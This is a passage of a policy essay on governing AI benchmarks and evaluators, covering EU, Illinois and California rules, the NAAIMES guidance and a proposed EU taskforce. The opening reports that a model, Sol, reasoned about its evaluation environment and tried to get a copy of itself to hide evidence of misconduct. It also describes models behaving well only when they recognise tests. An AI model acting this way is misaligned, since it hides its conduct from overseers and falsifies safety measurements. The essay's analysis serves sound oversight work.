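Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured rate is 2%. Another model that breaks the rule in only 5% of real tasks but recognises 20% of the tests would have a measured rate of 4%, so the benchmark would rank the more dangerous model as safer. Secret items would not necessarily help, because a new item can still look like a test. A second evaluator who used the same items would probably get the same misleading result.

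There is evidence that models notice such things. When METR tested Sol in June 2026, it observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not report how often this happened or how much it changed Sol's behaviour, so there is no figure to put into the formula. OpenAI also told METR about incidents that occurred while it was using Sol internally, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

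METR was somewhat reassured that this misconduct was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But catching clumsy misconduct does not prove that a company would catch careful misconduct. METR expects the evidence to become harder to interpret. If a future model misbehaves much less in tests, it may have become safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection.

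According to METR, an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle which explanation is right. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems so they could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday work. An independent body with that access could help, but one that only sends test questions to a finished model would not have those records.

### Who decides what to measure?

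Many benchmarks lack a clear definition of the skill they are meant to test. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a disputed definition or none, and just under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the right thing. For example, an engineer may take "mathematical ability" to mean accuracy in a particular job, while a psychologist may take it to mean similarity to human thinking. An administrator has to choose one meaning before anyone can judge whether the test is valid.

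The paper's deeper objection is that AI research is a "closed cycle" in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them and profit from their use. Benchmarks in turn influence which systems get built. Most popular language benchmarks test only English, so a developer gains little prestige from improving a model in a less widely used language. Researchers who work on those languages can write their own benchmarks, but they can't easily make the rest of the field care about the scores.

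*The Benchmark Trap* welcomes more rigorous and transparent testing but warns against fixing individual faults without asking who holds power over evaluation. It does not assess independent administrators, but its warning is a serious criticism of the financial model when applied to AI. A new administrator could remove every conflict of interest from an English coding benchmark without asking why that skill deserves so much attention. LIBOR's reformers faced this question less, because borrowers and lenders already agreed that they needed an interest rate.

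The paper calls for people with different interests and experience to take part in choosing, debating and auditing evaluations, and for regulators to provide places where these people can contest the results. Voting on a site such as Arena does not meet this demand, because visitors can choose between two answers but have no say in how the site uses their votes. The paper favors repeated tests for particular places and uses over a single general score. Local users would probably learn more from such tests, but the tests would cost more in total and make models harder to compare across countries.

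A defender of independent administration can reply that somebody still has to run these tests honestly, whoever chooses their subject. An administrator that no developer controls can admit a mistake without damaging its own product and apply the correction to every model. Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath supports this reply, although the errors lasted 19 months. OpenAI's audits show, however, that a developer may also expose faults. Outsiders found problems in SWE-bench Verified partly because they could read the items, so independence works better when people outside the administrator can inspect the test.

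This reply addresses the concern about errors better than the concern about power, because correcting a wrong answer in a mathematics benchmark does not create a test of medical advice in Swahili. An administrator could reserve part of its budget for subjects that users propose and developers have not requested. Bodies outside the main AI companies can also choose subjects that matter to them, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did with its tasks on fraud and phishing.

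## Should the rules be voluntary, run by industry or set by law?

Recent laws in the European Union, California and Illinois cover AI developers or the people who audit them. None sets rules for running an AI benchmark, so an administrator such as Arena or Epoch AI needs no licence under them. Anyone who wants finance-style rules for benchmarks therefore has to decide who would enforce them. The choice matters most when a developer refuses access or makes a false claim about a score, or when an administrator does its job badly.

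### Five ways to enforce the rules

**Voluntary standards** such as AEF-1 are quick to write and easy to change when someone finds a new way to cheat, and small evaluators can adopt the parts they can afford. But a developer can decline to take part. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and OpenAI's four assessors can see only what the company agreed to show them.

**An industry consortium** brings in people who build similar systems and know how tests can be gamed, and its members pay for the test. It can write penalties into its contracts. The TPC has fined companies for misusing its database tests, and MLCommons can refuse a safety grade. But a consortium can penalize only companies that join it or enter its tests.

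**Accredited private evaluators** would give the public some assurance of quality without requiring a government to hire every specialist. A public body would check the evaluators, who could still compete and try different methods. Accreditation alone would not give them access to a developer's systems.

**A public supervisor of evaluators** would go further and inspect their work. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The argument for a supervisor is that developers may prefer lenient evaluators, and readers of a report can't easily tell which ones are lenient.

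**Direct testing by government** does not depend on developers' fees, and a legislature can give the testers a right of access. The American and British institutes that test OpenAI's models have no such right under their voluntary agreements.

| Arrangement | Who can compel access? | Who can punish a false claim about a score? | Who can remove a bad administrator or evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
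| Voluntary standard | Nobody | Nobody, though critics can object publicly | Nobody, though users can stop relying on it |
| Industry consortium | The consortium, from companies that enter | The consortium, by withdrawing results or fining members | The members |
| Accredited private evaluators | Nobody, unless another law requires an audit | The accrediting body, if an evaluator made the claim | The accrediting body |
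| Public supervisor | The supervisor, if its powers extend to developers | The supervisor, if an evaluator made the claim | The supervisor |
| Direct government testing | The government, if the law allows it | The government, if the developer misled its officials | The legislature or the courts |

### What the EU can demand from developers

The EU has the strongest powers of access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to check that developers meet their legal duties or to investigate serious risks. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

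The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. It can also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators similar access, but his company's agreements gave them less.

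The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. This would help to protect secret test items when a closed model runs on the developer's servers. Without this power, ARC Prize has to rely on developers' promises.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

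If the Commission hires outside experts, it chooses them itself, usually after an open call. A developer can object to an expert but can't pick a friendlier one, which factories in Gujarat could do under the old audit system. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them if serious doubts arise about their independence.

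Uuk (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, had criticised the draft regulation for lacking the declarations of interests. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* compares the draft with the rules at other EU agencies. The medicines agency checks for employment in the industry over the past three years, and the food safety agency requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

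The final text answers part of this criticism, but it does not expressly mention research grants or free computing credits, two ties that Uuk wanted it to cover. Its articles on evaluations also do not require the Commission to publish its findings, so if the Commission discovered that a developer had made little effort on a safety test, buyers of the model might never hear about it.

Developers can also hire their own evaluators to help meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the resulting views as open to change, so the proposal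 is not yet an accreditation system.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audit requirement begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws in California and New York mostly rely on documents that developers write about themselves. In Illinois, an independent auditor will have to check whether a developer complies with the law, which requires developers, for example, to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results.

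Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, the same arrangement that made auditors lenient in Gujarat. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a customer or rival who suspects a poor audit cannot sue under it.

California passed two laws about evaluators in September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must consider whether applicants are free from the control of the companies they assess. Evaluators may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on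 the result.

This rule still leaves an evaluator with reason to worry about its next contract.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but they have some incentive to do so. If someone later claims that an AI system caused harm, a court can consider an audit that follows the state's standards. The audit does not settle the case, but a developer may value it as evidence of care. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by setting up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

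Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, argued in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

The second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 if they check the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not review their own work and must describe any gaps in the evidence they received. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

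AB 1405 also forbids auditors to discuss a job with a company while they are auditing it. AEF-1's checklist has no direct question about such talks, so a METR evaluator was able to answer "No" to the employment question while discussing a job at Anthropic. But the California law would probably not have applied, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up research.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law drops this ban, although the state agency can adopt further standards. Uuk recommended the same ban for the EU's experts, but the Commission's article on their independence does not include it. In both places, an auditor could hope for a job offer as soon as the work ends.

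### Does any of this cover benchmarks?

An audit examines a developer, whereas a rule for administrators would govern how they write, run and correct tests. A developer could pass an Illinois audit while advertising a score from a faulty benchmark, and Epoch AI could publish a wrong score for a developer that had obeyed every law.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it regulates | Rules on who may run a benchmark |
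|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Commission's July rules | In force | Developers of general-purpose models, and experts the Commission hires | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | The largest developers | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Evaluators that want the state designation | None, but applicants must list the benchmarks they plan to use |
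| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | None that is legally binding |

SB 813 comes closest. The state could reject an evaluator that proposed a poor benchmark, which would give the benchmark's administrator a reason to improve it. But the administrator would have no duty to disclose its funding, investigate complaints or correct errors.

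AB 1405 could indirectly affect some administrators. If a developer had to run certain safety tests to comply with California law, a company hired to audit those tests would need to register. Publishing a leaderboard would not normally count as such an audit.

The EU's law on financial benchmarks shows that a legislature can regulate administrators directly. It applies to AI rankings only in the unusual case where a ranking determines payments under a contract that the law covers.

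### Advertising and securities law

General American law already covers some misleading claims about benchmarks, regardless of who ran the test. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and companies can sue rivals over false statements in advertisements. Securities law prohibits false statements that matter to investors and true statements that mislead because they leave out an important fact.

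An invented score would be an easy case for a court. It would probably also be easy to decide a case in which a developer secretly trained a model on the answers and then advertised the score as proof of general ability. Llama 4 Maverick is harder because Meta did label the tested version "Experimental", and a court would have to decide whether that was enough to tell people that the released model was different.

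Selective publication is even harder to challenge. If a developer tests 27 variants and advertises the best score, that score is still true. A challenger would have to show that leaving out the other 26 misled a reasonable buyer or mattered to investors, and there is little evidence of how much benchmark scores affect buyers or investors. The records of private tests also belong to the developer or the administrator, so an outsider may not know that other variants were tested.

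A code of conduct would make these cases easier to prove. If a senior manager had signed a statement that the developer tested only two variants, an investigator would only have to find a third variant. General law is much less useful against an accurately reported score from a flawed test, since the developer may have reported exactly what the administrator measured.

### A European taskforce on standards

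*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), proposes a public body that would supervise evaluations more directly. It would be a group of vetted independent researchers within the EU's AI institutions. The group would set standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI and update them about once a year, or sooner if necessary.

The standards would promote four qualities. The result should be correct under the test conditions (internal validity) and informative about the outside world (external validity). Other people should be able to repeat the test and get a consistent result (reproducibility), and to run the test on their own systems without much extra work (portability).

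The taskforce would approve third-party evaluators and review them periodically. It would also set standards for their conduct, following an earlier proposal for a body modelled on the PCAOB. It would audit the methods and results of tests by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office itself. Approving evaluators and auditing their tests are separate safeguards, because a competent and independent evaluator can still run a bad test.

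Developers would have to show the taskforce their scores, prompts and tools, and record how many hours their staff spent on each evaluation, which could reveal a half-hearted effort on a safety test. The taskforce would also need access to versions of a model without its safety restrictions, because those restrictions can hide what the model can do.

Paskov and colleagues considered placing the taskforce in either the EU's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or an advisory forum, which can include industry experts. Using the forum would make it easier to recruit people who know the latest models, but would also bring back some of the conflicts of interest that the taskforce was meant to control.

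Neither home would give the taskforce the PCAOB's powers. The European Commission says the scientific panel supports enforcement and advises the AI Office. A taskforce within the panel could recommend dropping a bad evaluator, but only the Commission could do so. The taskforce would also be auditing the AI Office while working for it. To punish evaluators and criticise the AI Office freely, it would probably need a new law and a separate budget.

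The Commission's July 2026 rules allow a standing list of experts but do not create the taskforce. The AI Office's proposed scores would cover some of the vetting, but no separate body yet inspects the evaluators' work.

### What governments have agreed on

Public institutes have also started to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul.

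Under the guidance, evaluators should decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. They should then inspect the items where possible and check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models. When comparing models, they should always mark answers the same way.

Evaluators have more freedom with prompts and settings. Under the guidance, the choice depends on what they want to know. Every model should get the same prompt if the aim is to learn how models respond to it, but each may need a different one if the aim is to find out the most it can do. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflect a disagreement over this choice. An administrator could reasonably publish both scores, as ARC Prize did.

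NAAIMES also warns that automated marking can push evaluators towards skills that are easy to mark this way. An official test could similarly push a whole field towards the skills it covers, because developers would get no credit for the others.

The guidance is voluntary and is meant for people who run existing automated tests. It does not cover building new benchmarks, interpreting results, red-teaming or testing how models tend to behave. NAAIMES plans to work next on tests of AI agents, which already produce some of the most disputed scores.

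### Cost and small administrators

Legal duties could drive out the small groups that write many of the best tests. When California considered an earlier version of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the field was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a second analysis for the California Assembly.

Supervision also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency expected that version of the bill to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared the whole cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university group probably could not. The estimate may not apply to the final law, and a state can cover some of the cost with taxes or charge small firms less.

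Administrators can disclose their sponsors and publish their corrections for very little money, but oversight committees and repeated testing cost far more. A law could therefore require disclosure from every administrator and reserve the expensive duties for a few benchmarks. The French institute in NAAIMES suggests a similar approach to testing, starting with cheap tests and continuing only if the results could change a decision.

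### One official test

If a government approved one benchmark for each skill, developers would have a strong reason to train for it. A model might then improve on the official test but hardly at all elsewhere. Any mistake in the test would also affect every developer and every decision that relied on it. SWE-bench Verified had no official status, yet developers competed on it for well over a year before OpenAI published its audit of the faulty problems.

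A government can avoid much of this by approving procedures instead of tests. Several administrators could write their own secret items, provided they all disclosed their funding, kept logs and corrected errors for every model. The portability that the taskforce aims for would help, because one evaluator could then run another's test without rebuilding the software.

The drawback is that different tests may rank the same models differently, and buyers would have to work out why. Developers could also advertise whichever approved test ranked their models highest. An approval scheme would therefore need a rule that anyone who quotes one approved score must also link to the others.

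### Capture

Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise, and AI regulators will depend on developers for much of their expertise. California's SB 813 requires the state to hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which rules are practical, but they may also agree on standards that all their employers can easily meet.

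Excluding industry entirely would also have drawbacks. Paskov and colleagues worry that a public body could struggle to match industry salaries, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules could slow its work or cut it off from people with useful knowledge. One compromise is to let developers give evidence publicly but leave the decisions to people who do not work for them.

A government may also favour its own country's companies, so it would be safer to have different bodies promote the AI industry and test its products, and to let outside evaluators publish results that contradict the official ones.

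### Slow rules in a fast field

A law that named a particular benchmark could easily be out of date before it took effect. AB 1405's registration rule takes effect about 28 months after California passed the law, while the best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing lasting duties into law and leaving the technical details to guidance. A duty to keep complete logs would make sense for almost any benchmark, even if its items changed quickly. AB 1405 partly takes this approach by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards where they exist. The Commission similarly decides case by case what access it needs.

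Flexible rules leave more to the judgement of officials and evaluators, so developers may find them less predictable. They also work badly if no good standards exist. Paskov and colleagues warn that an official standard may make people feel safer than they should and pay less attention to other protections. This risk is serious when models can recognise a test.

### Which benchmarks should the law cover?

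The EU narrowed its financial rules so that the full requirements apply mainly to widely used benchmarks. AI legislation could also leave out most benchmarks, but how widely a benchmark is used would be a poor guide to whether the law should cover it. An error in a popular chatbot ranking may do little harm, while a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may have only a handful of users and still determine whether a dangerous model is released.

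It would make more sense to ask what depends on the score. The full rules could apply to a benchmark when:

- a law or regulator uses its score to decide which duties a developer has;
- a developer relies on it to show that a model is safe enough to release;
- a government uses it to choose between products in a large purchase;
- contracts above a set value pay out according to its results.

Other benchmarks would need only basic disclosure. A student could still publish a new test without forming a committee, and developers could keep using experimental benchmarks in research.

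This approach could be unfair to people who never wanted their test to become important. A university group might write a biology benchmark for a paper and learn two years later that a regulator had started using it. The group should not have to pay for audits. Whoever wants to rely on the score could instead fund an independent administrator to take over the test, with the group's agreement, or choose a benchmark that already meets the rules.
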